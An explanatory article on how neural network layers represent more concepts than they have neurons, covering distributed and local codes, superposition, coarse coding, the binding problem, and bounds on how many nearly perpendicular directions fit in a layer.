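# How a limited number of neurons can represent a much larger number of concepts

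## What it means to spread a concept over many neurons

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a layer is called a neuron, or unit. (In discussions of the brain, "neuron" means a nerve cell.) A layer of a large language model has thousands of neurons, but the model appears to handle far more concepts than that, including languages, cities, chemical elements, programming errors and tones of voice. If every concept needed its own neuron, the layer would not have enough. The usual explanation is that concepts share neurons. Each concept is a pattern over many neurons, each neuron is part of many patterns, and any one input contains only a few concepts.

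The limit is on the total number of neurons in the layer. A single concept may use all of them, and the layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons because different concepts reuse the same neurons.

### An example with three neurons

Take a layer with n = 3 neurons. For any one input the layer holds three numbers, which together make up its activation vector, a point in three-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network carries, and a concept is a feature that a person would name. Suppose this layer carries M = 4 features, and that each has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of weights over all three neurons:

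| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is in French | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mentions a dog | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| is a question | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| contains a number | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The layer multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results. If "is in French" has strength 2 and the sentence contains no dog, question or number, the activation vector is (2, 2, 2). If the French sentence is about a dog, and both features have strength 2, the vector is (2, 2, 2) + (2, −2, −2) = (4, 0, 0). Neurons 2 and 3 are then zero, although both features use them.

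A readout, or decoder, recovers the features from the neuron values. It is linear if it only takes a weighted sum of those values. The obvious linear readout here multiplies each neuron's value by the feature's weight on that neuron, adds the three products and divides by 3. For the plain French sentence, it correctly gives (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2 for French, but it gives (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 for the dog, whose true value is zero. This false signal, called interference, arises because the directions overlap. The layer has four directions, and three-dimensional space has room for only three at right angles to one another. Replacing negative readings with zero removes the error but makes the readout nonlinear.

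How well this works depends on k, the number of features active at once. With k = 1, the corrected readout is exact. With k = 2, as in the French sentence about a dog, it picks out the right two features but reads each as 4/3 instead of 2. With all four features at equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0, 0), the same vector as for a sentence with none of them, so no readout could tell the two apart. The code therefore needs sparse features, meaning that k stays small compared with M. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar example with three directions at 120 degrees on two neurons. There too, one active feature is recovered exactly, but three equally active features give the same vector as none.

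The features in the example come from a table, but nobody has such a table for a trained network, and even the word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures of "cat" and "car" as well as the two themselves. The second, properties that people understand, is too narrow because a network might detect a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They leaned towards the third, properties that would each reliably get their own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but admitted that this is slightly circular. Every count of features in a real model depends on this unsettled definition.

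### Local and distributed codes

The idea of sharing neurons is much older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) began with the simplest scheme, a local code, which has one unit for each item. They acknowledged that a local code is easy to understand and build because the network's layout mirrors that of the knowledge. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

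They argued for the distributed code partly on the basis of how much information each unit conveys. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, which is 1 bit if it is on half the time. In a local code for a thousand equally likely items, with one item present at a time, each unit is on a thousandth of the time and conveys about 0.011 bits, so nearly all of the units' capacity goes unused. Broadly tuned, overlapping units do better. Hinton and colleagues showed this for spatial positions, calling the method coarse coding, and noted that it works only when the items are sparse.

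Overlap between patterns also affects learning. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of its chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network generalizes to gorillas without any extra mechanism. When the items are unrelated, the same overlap does harm, which they call interference. Keeping all patterns at right angles would avoid interference but would also prevent this generalization. A distributed code also needs no spare unit for a new concept. This matters because a spare unit with the right connections would be hard to find. Among a million units, each with ten thousand random connections, they put the chance that any unit connects to a particular set of six others at one in a million.

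In their simplest distributed scheme, "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns over the same units, so the network can hardly hold both at once. They addressed this by giving each role in a sentence its own group of units. A single group can also hold several items if their directions are added together, as in the three-neuron example, but this works only while k is small.

### Composition and superposition

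A code can save neurons in two different ways, and the word "distributed" is used for both. Olah (2023) distinguished them in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, using examples of coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. If there are four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen coloured shapes to represent with neurons that are either on or off.

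Four colours and four shapes can be combined into sixteen coloured shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square switches on the "red" and "square" neurons. A dense code uses only four, because four on/off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, one for each coloured shape.

The eight-neuron code uses fewer neurons because it represents each object as a combination of a color and a shape. Red squares and red circles share the neuron for red, so whatever a later layer learns about "red" applies to both. No neuron is shared between unrelated things. The drawback is that the code does not record which color belongs to which shape, so a red circle beside a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle beside a red square. The sixteen-neuron local code does not have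 this problem, which Hinton and colleagues had described as the binding problem.

The four-neuron code saves neurons by using the most extreme form of superposition. Items share neurons even when they have nothing in common, which works because only one item is present at a time. Two objects at once would produce nonsense. A weighted sum of the four neurons also cannot, in general, pick out "red".

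Olah argues that composition and superposition trade off against each other. If each neuron is either on or off, n neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns. M features that can occur in any combination need 2ᴹ patterns, so M can be no larger than n. If the features never occur together, M can be as large as 2ⁿ, though reading them back then takes a nonlinear step. With twenty neurons, the first case allows 20 features and the second about a million. If at most two features can occur at a time, simple counting gives a limit of 1,447, though a practical readout may not exist. General statements that distributed codes both generalize well and hold more features than neurons are therefore suspect, because the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition.

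Another of Thorpe's codes mixes the two. The colours share one set of neurons and the shapes share another, so "green" is neurons A and B together and "square" is D and E together, but any colour can still combine with any shape. Researchers suppose that language models do something similar, with features that lie along overlapping directions and combine a few at a time.

The distinction also affects what counts as having more concepts than neurons. A network that handles sixteen coloured shapes with eight neurons does not have more features than neurons if its features are the four colours and the four shapes. Only superposition gives more features than neurons. Features are not always easy to identify from outside, because a successful readout does not show which ones a network uses. In the local code, a linear readout that adds up the four neurons for red things detects red perfectly,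 yet Olah thinks it wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers usually arrive at the idea of superposition through polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. These neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, as an example with just two features and two neurons can show.

If "is in French" has the direction (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" has the direction (0, 1), each neuron has one meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for French and (−0.71, 0.71) for dogs. French at strength 2 then produces the activations (1.41, 1.41), and a dog at strength 2 produces (−1.41, 1.41). Neuron 2 responds equally to both features, while neuron 1 rises for French and falls for dogs, so both neurons are polysemantic. Each feature can still be read separately. When both have strength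 2, the activation vector is (0, 2.83), and the weighted sum 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 2.83 returns 2 for French, apart from rounding. The features don't interfere because their directions are still at right angles, and the two neurons still hold exactly two features.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions, not single neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder recovers each feature to within a stated error. The rotated code doesn't qualify because its directions don't overlap. Olah sets rotation aside as a third, "trivial" sense of a distributed code.

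The rotation explanation is more plausible in some layers than in others. In some parts of a network, such as the vectors that represent words, rotating all the vectors and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The neurons there are arbitrary axes, so polysemantic neurons are unsurprising. In other layers, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions that Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with individual neurons, so polysemantic neurons in these layers need more explanation. Superposition is one possible explanation.

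### The linear representation hypothesis

So far the examples have assumed that features are directions whose contributions add up. As a claim about real networks this is the linear representation hypothesis. Write a for the activation vector, xᵢ for the value of feature i and dᵢ for its direction. Then

a ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_M d_M.

The features may be very complicated functions of the input, as only the mapping from feature values to the activation vector has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect this mapping to be linear because weighted sums make up most of what a network computes, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step, while other formats would take several.

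Storing features linearly does not ensure that a linear readout can recover them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the first property, linear representation, from the second, linear accessibility. For example, the three-neuron code stores four features as a plain sum, but its linear readout gave a value of −2/3 for "dog" when no dog was present.

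Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding features that are directions, however many, doesn't show what else the network does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Known counterexamples include features that trace out circles, such as the days of the week.

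The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". They propose testing one feature at a time, for a named model, layer and set of inputs, and asking separately whether a linear readout can find the feature and whether the network uses it. They show how much the result can depend on the choice of feature with a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear readouts for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while readouts for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not store the board linearly.

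The ideas of shared neurons and of directions developed separately. Hinton and colleagues introduced the first idea, shared neurons, in 1986. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, support a kind of arithmetic: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This arithmetic does not always work. One later set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies on a common test but under 30 per cent on a larger one, as Lee and colleagues recount. Arora and colleagues (2018) studied linear structure in the vectors of words with several senses. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed to explain whole networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms, but polysemantic neurons made this harder. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues combined the two ideas by training small toy models that stored more sparse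 features than they had neurons, though they called it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. The number of new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, by Lee and colleagues' count.

For large language models, the combined account is a well-supported working hypothesis. Linear readouts find many features, and adding a direction to the activation vector often changes the output in the expected way. Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, find very many directions with a recognizable meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an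 established fact. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and methods like the sparse autoencoder can return interpretable directions from a layer that has no superposition.

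## How many patterns a group of neurons can form

A local code, which uses one neuron for each item, can represent 100 items with 100 neurons that are each either on or off. If each item is instead represented by a different pair of active neurons, the same 100 neurons can represent 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 items. The number rises steeply if more neurons can be active at once.

| Neurons on in each pattern | Number of patterns | Bits |
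|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 100 | 6.6 |
| exactly 2 | 4,950 | 12.3 |
| exactly 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| exactly 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 96 |
| any number | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one.

The local code conveys so few bits because its neurons are rarely on. With 100 equally likely items, each neuron is on 1 per cent of the time and conveys only 0.08 bits on average. A neuron that is on 10 per cent of the time conveys 0.47 bits on average. A hundred such neurons would convey 47 bits if they were independent, but requiring exactly ten to be on reduces this to 44.

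These counts assume that only one item is present. If two items with ten neurons each are present and their patterns don't overlap, 20 neurons are on, and 184,756 different patterns of ten fit inside those 20. If all 1.7 × 10¹³ patterns stood for items, it would be impossible to tell which two were meant. In the local code, any combination of the 100 items can be read correctly. The number of patterns is therefore only an upper limit on the number of useful items, and how much lower the usable number is depends on what the patterns are for.

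### Coarse coding

Patterns with many neurons on are well suited to representing positions. Hinton and colleagues asked in their 1986 chapter how accurately n on/off neurons can record the position of a single dot in a plane. A local code divides the plane into separate cells, with one neuron for each. A hundred neurons make a ten-by-ten grid, so a dot moving straight across passes through only 10 cells. This code's accuracy therefore grows as the square root of n in a plane, and as the q-th root of n in a space with q dimensions, where a dimension can be any quantity that varies, such as size or orientation. In six dimensions, a million neurons distinguish only 10 values along each dimension, and distinguishing 20 values takes 64 million neurons.

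In coarse coding, each neuron instead responds to a dot anywhere in a large circular zone, and the zones overlap heavily. One active neuron gives only a rough position, but the dot must lie where the zones of all the active neurons overlap. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the set of active neurons changes as the dot moves along a straight line through the space. They assumed that the centres of the zones lie at random, and reasoned as follows:

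1. The set of active neurons changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The dot crosses two edges for every zone on its path, one going in and one coming out.
2. A zone is on the path only if its centre lies within one radius, r, of the line.
3. In a plane, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r. The number of zones on the path is therefore proportional to n × r.
4. In q dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has q − 1 dimensions, so the number of zones, and with it the accuracy, is proportional to n × r^(q−1).

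For example, if a square with sides of length 1 contains 100 zones of radius 0.1, the strip has an area of 0.2 and contains about 20 centres. The set of active neurons therefore changes nearly 40 times along the line, while the grid gave 10 cells. In six dimensions the radius matters much more, because doubling it multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. Accuracy is also proportional to n, not to its sixth root.

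In one dimension, r^(q−1) equals 1, so broad zones save no neurons. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* explains the saving in higher dimensions in terms of boundaries. Each on/off neuron supplies one boundary, between the points that turn it on and the points that don't. Dividing a space into many small regions takes a lot of boundary, and a large zone has more boundary than a small one.

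Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, described a regular arrangement of coarse grids that makes the reduction in neurons easy to check. Three coarse grids replace one fine grid in a plane. Their cells are three fine cells wide, and each grid is shifted diagonally by one fine cell from the last. Each has a ninth as many cells as the fine grid, so the three together have a third as many. A position activates one cell in each coarse grid, and only the correct fine cell lies within all three active cells. In q dimensions, using D coarse grids with cells D fine cells wide reduces the number of cells by a factor of D^(q−1). Sullins gave the example of a visual system that distinguishes 100 values on each of 10 properties, which would take 10²⁰ neurons in a local code. Coarse cells ten units wide would cut this to 10¹¹, still about as many neurons as a human brain has.

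When zones are broad and several dots are close together, each zone may contain more than one dot, and two dots can together turn on every neuron that a third would. Coarse coding therefore locates a single dot accurately but is poor at distinguishing neighbouring dots. Hinton and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the zones should be about as wide as the distance between dots that are present at the same time. When the dots are so dense that half the neurons in a local code would be on, coarse coding performs worse than the local code.

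Another limit comes from how later neurons use the code. Nearby dots turn on nearly the same neurons, so they have nearly the same effects on anything that sums those neurons' activity. The chapter concluded that coarse coding is useful only when the effect a dot should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. Most spatial tasks meet this condition at a fine enough scale, but a task that requires opposite responses to two neighbouring positions does not.

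The derivation also assumes neurons that never misfire. For noisy neurons, Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a stimulus affects the neurons' activity. They too found that the benefit of broad tuning depends on the number of dimensions. Width makes no difference in two dimensions, and broader is always better in higher dimensions. According to *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* (2004), broader is not always better when the range of stimuli is finite. Narrow tuning is then better in one and two dimensions, and there is a best width from three dimensions upwards. *MSE-based analysis of optimal tuning functions predicts phenomena observed in sensory neurons* (2010) used the average squared error of the estimated stimulus instead, and found that the best width shrinks as dimensions are added,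 provided the tuning curves are wide enough compared with their spacing. The 32-fold gain comes from counting regions with perfect neurons, so it doesn't carry over directly to nerve cells. Some brain researchers also doubt that the brain relies on distributed codes.

### Why different patterns are not always enough

A code can give every item its own pattern and still leave a neuron in the next layer unable to separate the items correctly. Hinton and colleagues showed this with three-letter strings that begin with w or l, continue with i or e, and end with g or r. Of the eight possible strings, they counted only "wig" and "leg" as words. If there is one neuron for each letter in each position, every string has a unique pattern. But a single output neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of these inputs cannot come on for the two words and stay off for the other six strings.

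No choice of weights works. "Wig" and "leg" together contain w, i, l, e and two g's, and so do the non-words "weg" and "lig". For any weights, the two words therefore have the same combined score as the two non-words, so no threshold can have both words above it and both non-words below. The pattern contains the information, but this readout can't extract it. A neuron for each whole word would solve the problem, but one neuron for the pair "wi" and one for the pair "le" would be enough. If these two and the neuron for g each have weight 1, the words score 2 and every other string scores 1 or less.

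The example might suggest that shared neurons fail whenever similar items need unrelated effects, as with "cat" and "cap", whose spellings are close and whose meanings are not. Hinton and colleagues argued that they can work even then. They considered a middle layer in which each neuron comes on for any of w words, such as all four-letter words that begin with "he". Each of these neurons excites every element of meaning that belongs to any of its words, and an element comes on only if all the active middle neurons excite it. All the correct elements come on. A wrong one comes on only by bad luck, with probability

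(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u,

where u is the number of middle neurons on for each word and p is the fraction of words that have the element in their meaning. With u = 10, w = 40 and p = 0.01, this probability is about 1 in 77,000, and the layer has four times as many words as neurons. With p = 0.1 it is about 85 per cent. So the arrangement works only if each element of meaning is rare, which is sparsity again, this time in the output.

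They also trained a small network of this kind on 20 words, with 20 neurons in the middle layer, and it reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. Because the network had as many middle neurons as words, this test could not show that fewer neurons than words would be enough. But removing one neuron usually caused slightly more errors on several words, rather than the complete loss of one word, which showed that the words shared neurons.

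### The binding problem

Two dots cause a different kind of failure. Suppose one group of neurons records horizontal positions and another records vertical positions. A dot at (3, 7) turns on neuron 3 in the first group and neuron 7 in the second. Add a dot at (5, 2), and neurons 3 and 5 are on in the first group and neurons 2 and 7 in the second. Dots at (3, 2) and (5, 7) would turn on the same four neurons. The code records all the coordinates but not which belong together, just as the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes did not record which colour went with which shape. Sullins noted that the confusion grows quickly, because m points in q dimensions give m^q ways to combine one value from each dimension, and only m of these are real points. Three points in three dimensions give 27 combinations, 24 of them false.

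Conjunctive coding avoids this by assigning neurons to combinations of values. With 100 positions on each of two axes, a neuron for every pair of positions requires 10,000 neurons, compared with 200 when each axis is coded separately. This is the same as the local code for positions, so accuracy improves just as slowly as neurons are added, and the code becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

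A neuron that responds to several combinations of features can reduce the number of neurons needed. O'Reilly and Busby's *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* gives an example with three colours and three shapes. There are 18 possible scenes with two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Six neurons, one for each colour and each shape, produce only nine patterns for these scenes, so every pattern stands for two scenes. Adding a seventh neuron that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle gives all 18 scenes different patterns. Using a separate neuron for each coloured shape would take nine neurons. The seventh neuron has no simple meaning of its own and is useful only in combination with the other six.

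O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid, such as which object was at a given location and whether it was above or below the other. Its middle layer had 200 neurons for 62,400 possible scenes. Even 16 on/off neurons can form enough patterns to give every scene its own, so this ratio is weaker evidence than the network's performance on new scenes. After training on about a quarter of the scenes, the network was roughly 95 per cent correct on familiar objects in new locations. On objects that were not in its training, its error rate levelled off at about 15 per cent. Many neurons in the middle layer responded to loose combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location or object features alone.

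### Holding several symbols at once

Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, worked out how many items a shared code can hold at once. In their memories, each of M symbols has its own pattern, an arbitrary subset of n on/off neurons. Storing a symbol turns on all the neurons in its pattern, and a symbol counts as present if all its neurons are on. Storing more symbols turns on more neurons, until all the neurons of a symbol that was never stored happen to be on. They called such a symbol a ghost, and defined the memory's capacity, k, as the number of symbols it can hold before the risk of any ghost passes a chosen level P.

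The simplest case to analyse is one in which each neuron belongs to each symbol's pattern with probability s, independently of everything else. After k symbols have gone in, a given neuron is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. A neuron rules out a particular absent symbol if it belongs to that symbol's pattern and is off, which has probability s(1 − s)^k. The absent symbol becomes a ghost only if none of the n neurons rules it out, with probability

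(1 − s(1 − s)^k)^n.

If s is too small, patterns have so few neurons that others easily cover them, and if it is too large, a few symbols fill the memory. The best value is s = 1/(k + 1). For large k, the probability for one absent symbol is then about e^(−0.368 n/k), and the risk of any ghost among M symbols is about M times that. Setting this risk equal to P gives

M ≈ P × e^(0.368 n/k), or n ≈ 2.72 × k × ln(M/P).

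The number of neurons needed therefore grows much more slowly with the vocabulary size M than with k, the number of symbols held at once. For a memory that holds 50 symbols at a time, doubling M requires only about 94 more neurons, whatever M was before, while doubling k doubles the number of neurons.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky compared this scheme with three others. All four have the same form.

| How the memory assigns patterns | Number of symbols, M | Risk of a ghost |
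|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized patterns with a strict limit on overlap | less than e^(0.367 n/k) | none |
| Random patterns of equal size | about 0.0086 × e^(0.468 n/k) | 1% |
| Each neuron joins each pattern at random | about 0.01 × e^(0.368 n/k) | 1% |
| A separate slot for each stored symbol | e^(0.347 n/k) | none |

The first scheme prevents ghosts by limiting how many neurons any two patterns share. If every pattern has ten neurons and no two share more than three, then three stored symbols cover at most nine neurons of any fourth, so the fourth cannot appear as a ghost. Sets of such patterns are hard to find, though. The paper's search program took minutes to produce good sets for 200 neurons and a capacity of five, and the time grew exponentially for harder cases.

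The slot scheme keeps stored symbols separate by dividing the neurons into k groups and writing one symbol into each. The symbol is written as a binary number, with half the group's neurons used for the number and half for its complement. With 400 neurons and ten slots, this gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible symbols. Random equal-sized patterns give about 1.2 million under the same conditions, with a 1 per cent risk of a ghost. So the exponential growth in M comes from using combinations of neurons, and overlapping the patterns of stored symbols adds little to it. The practical advantage of overlap is that a symbol has the same pattern every time, whereas in the slot scheme a reader has to check every slot to find it.

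They also tested the formula on a working network by Touretzky and Hinton that applied if-then rules to triples of letters. Its memory had 2,000 neurons for 15,625 possible triples, and each neuron responded to 216 of them. At a 1 per cent risk of a ghost, it held 48 triples at once, close to the predicted 51. Specifying 48 of the 15,625 triples takes about 466 bits, so the memory stored roughly a quarter of a bit per neuron.

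The symbols in this analysis are arbitrary labels, so similar patterns don't stand for similar things. But a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that learned English verbs used 460 neurons to represent 45,325 triples of speech sounds, and triples that sounded alike shared neurons. This overlap reduces capacity somewhat, but it allowed the network to generalize to verbs it had not learned.

### Graded neurons and finite precision

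Neurons in a modern network take graded values, not just on or off, which changes the number of patterns they can form. If a neuron's value could be any real number, known with perfect precision, a single neuron could hold unlimited information. For example, its decimal places could encode a whole library. Hinton and colleagues used on/off neurons partly to exclude this possibility from their argument.

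With finite precision the limit returns. Suppose each neuron's value lies between −R and R, and a reader can tell two values apart only if they differ by at least δ. One neuron then has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, and n neurons have at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^n

distinguishable states, a bound that Shi and colleagues include among their measures of capacity. Three neurons with values from −1 to 1 and a resolution of 0.5 have five values each and 125 states in all. The arrangement of directions cannot raise this number, because a readout receives only the activation vector. If two combinations of features produce the same state, no readout can separate them.

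This bound is more than high enough for the number of features people suppose language models have. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and giving each active feature one of 16 strengths takes another 400. A thousand on/off neurons can hold only 1,000 bits, but a thousand neurons with 256 distinguishable values each can hold up to 8,000, more than four times what is required. The bound does not establish whether any simple readout could recover the features, which depends on how close to perpendicular a million directions can be to one another in a thousand dimensions.

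## How many nearly independent directions fit in a layer

A thousand-dimensional space cannot contain a million mutually perpendicular directions, so when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of them must overlap. The dot product measures the overlap between two directions by multiplying their weights neuron by neuron and adding up the products. If both directions have length 1, meaning that each one's squared weights add up to 1, their overlap equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

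If a linear readout uses each feature's own direction, the overlap also gives the interference. In the three-neuron code, the directions for "is in French" and "mentions a dog" have an overlap of −1/3 after their weights are divided by √3 to give them length 1. When French had strength 2, this overlap produced a false reading of 2 × (−1/3) = −2/3 for the dog.

In a layer of n neurons, at most n directions can have no overlap with each other. Given n perpendicular directions of length 1, every activation vector is a weighted sum of them, and the weight on each is the vector's dot product with it. A vector perpendicular to all n would have only zero weights, so it would be the zero vector, which has no direction.

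### Random directions

The easiest way to get many directions with little overlap is to pick them at random. In a layer of n neurons, each neuron gets a weight of +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, so the direction has length 1. When two such directions are multiplied neuron by neuron, each product is equally likely to be +1/n or −1/n. Their overlap is the sum of these products, which is the average of n random signs and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The standard deviation is 0.58 for three neurons but only 0.03 for 1,000, where a typical pair is within two degrees of a right angle.

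A large set contains a huge number of pairs, though, and some will overlap much more than is typical. Garg and colleagues bound the risk in three steps:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest overlap to allow. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random values, the probability that a given pair exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
2. M directions form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that any pair fails is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs, which is less than M² × e^(−nε²/2).
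3. If M is no larger than e^(nε²/4), this total is below 1. Some random draw must then succeed, so a set of M directions with every overlap within ε exists.

| Neurons, n | Tolerance, ε | Directions guaranteed, e^(nε²/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.9 × 10⁹ |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

This calculation is the usual basis for the claim that a layer has room for exponentially many features, but the table shows that the claim depends heavily on the tolerance. With 1,000 neurons and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees only 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular ones that already fit. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many neurons for the same guarantee. With 1,000 neurons and a tolerance of 0.24, the formula guarantees a million directions, with every pair at least 76 degrees apart.

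The figure of 12 is low partly because the bound is loose. The true probability that a random pair in 1,000 dimensions overlaps by more than 0.1 is about 0.0015, roughly a ninth of the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, but using it raises 12 only to a few dozen. Requiring every pair to overlap by less than 0.1 limits the number more. More than 99.8 per cent of random pairs meet this condition however many directions there are, so a network that could still work with a few larger overlaps could use many more random directions than the formula suggests.

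For a fixed tolerance ε, even a cleverer arrangement can't make the number of directions grow faster than exponentially with the number of neurons. Alon proved in 2003 that keeping all overlaps among M directions below ε takes a number of neurons n at least proportional to log M / (ε² log(1/ε)), provided that ε is between 1/√M and 1/2. The number of directions can grow exponentially with nε², and Alon's result means that the exponent can be larger than this by at most a constant times log(1/ε). Garg and colleagues base their own lower limit on this result.

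### Designed directions

When the tolerance for overlap is tight, designing the directions helps a great deal, as an example with four neurons shows. Each direction gives two of the four neurons weights of size 1/√2, with either the same sign or opposite signs. Six pairs of neurons with two sign choices each make 12 directions. Two directions that share exactly one neuron overlap by 1/2 or −1/2, and all other pairs of directions are perpendicular.

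These 12 directions divide into three sets of four perpendicular directions. A set of n perpendicular directions in n dimensions is called an orthonormal basis, and two bases are mutually unbiased if every direction in one overlaps every direction in the other by 1/√n in size. Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues give a short proof in *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* that n dimensions have room for at most n/2 + 1 such bases. Known constructions reach this maximum when n is a power of 4. Since 1,024 is 4⁵, a layer with 1,024 neurons has room for 513 bases of 1,024 directions each, or 525,312 directions in total. No two of them overlap by more than 1/32, or about 0.03. For the same tolerance, the random estimate is e^(1/4), or about 1.3, which guarantees only one direction.

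Cameron and Seidel first constructed these sets, according to *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013). Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda (2008), in *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations*, describe how they arise from Kerdock sets, which are collections of matrices of zeros and ones in which the difference between any two is invertible. For 1,024 neurons, the Kerdock set contains 512 ten-by-ten matrices, and the construction works as follows:

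1. Label each neuron with a different string of ten binary digits.
2. Each matrix selects certain pairs of digits. For each neuron, multiply the two digits in every selected pair and add up the products. The neuron gets weight +1/32 if the sum is even and −1/32 if it is odd.
3. Choose any subset of the ten digits, and flip the sign of every neuron whose label has an odd number of ones in that subset. There are 1,024 subsets, so each matrix yields 1,024 directions. Any two of these agree in sign on exactly half the neurons, which makes them perpendicular.
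4. Two directions from different matrices agree on either 528 or 496 neurons and disagree on the rest. Their overlap is therefore 32/1,024 = 1/32 in size.
5. Add the 1,024 directions that each use a single neuron. Each overlaps every other direction in the set by 1/32 or not at all.

The fifth step is a complete local code, so this arrangement gives each of 1,024 features its own neuron and still has room for 524,288 more features.

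Such designs have limits that random directions don't. If overlaps may only be 0 or 1/√n, there can be at most n(n + 2)/2 directions, as Abdukhalikov and colleagues note, so the maximum grows with the square of n rather than exponentially. Most layer sizes also don't allow a full set. Boykin and colleagues show that there can be at most two mutually unbiased bases unless n is a perfect square, which rules out a third for 1,000 neurons. If there were three, we could rotate the space so that the first consisted of the single-neuron directions. Every direction in the other two would then have weights of ±1/√n, so the overlap between a direction from one and a direction from the other would be a whole number divided by n. That overlap could equal 1/√n only if √n were a whole number, and √1,000 is not.

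A layer with 1,000 neurons can still use smaller designs. Splitting 768 of the neurons into three groups of 256 gives 33,024 directions per group, or 99,072 in all, with no overlap above 1/16. That is over four times as many directions as the random estimate guarantees at a tolerance of 0.2, and the maximum overlap is less than a third of that tolerance.

Adding one direction at a time may not produce the largest possible set. Boykin and colleagues studied sets of directions with weights of ±1/√n in which every pair has an overlap of magnitude exactly 1/√n. They constructed sets that no further direction could be added to, although much larger sets exist in some of those dimensions.

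### The least overlap possible

Welch published a lower limit on overlap in 1974 while studying signals for communication systems that share a channel. For M directions of length 1 in n dimensions, with M larger than n, the largest overlap is at least

√((M − n) / (n(M − 1))).

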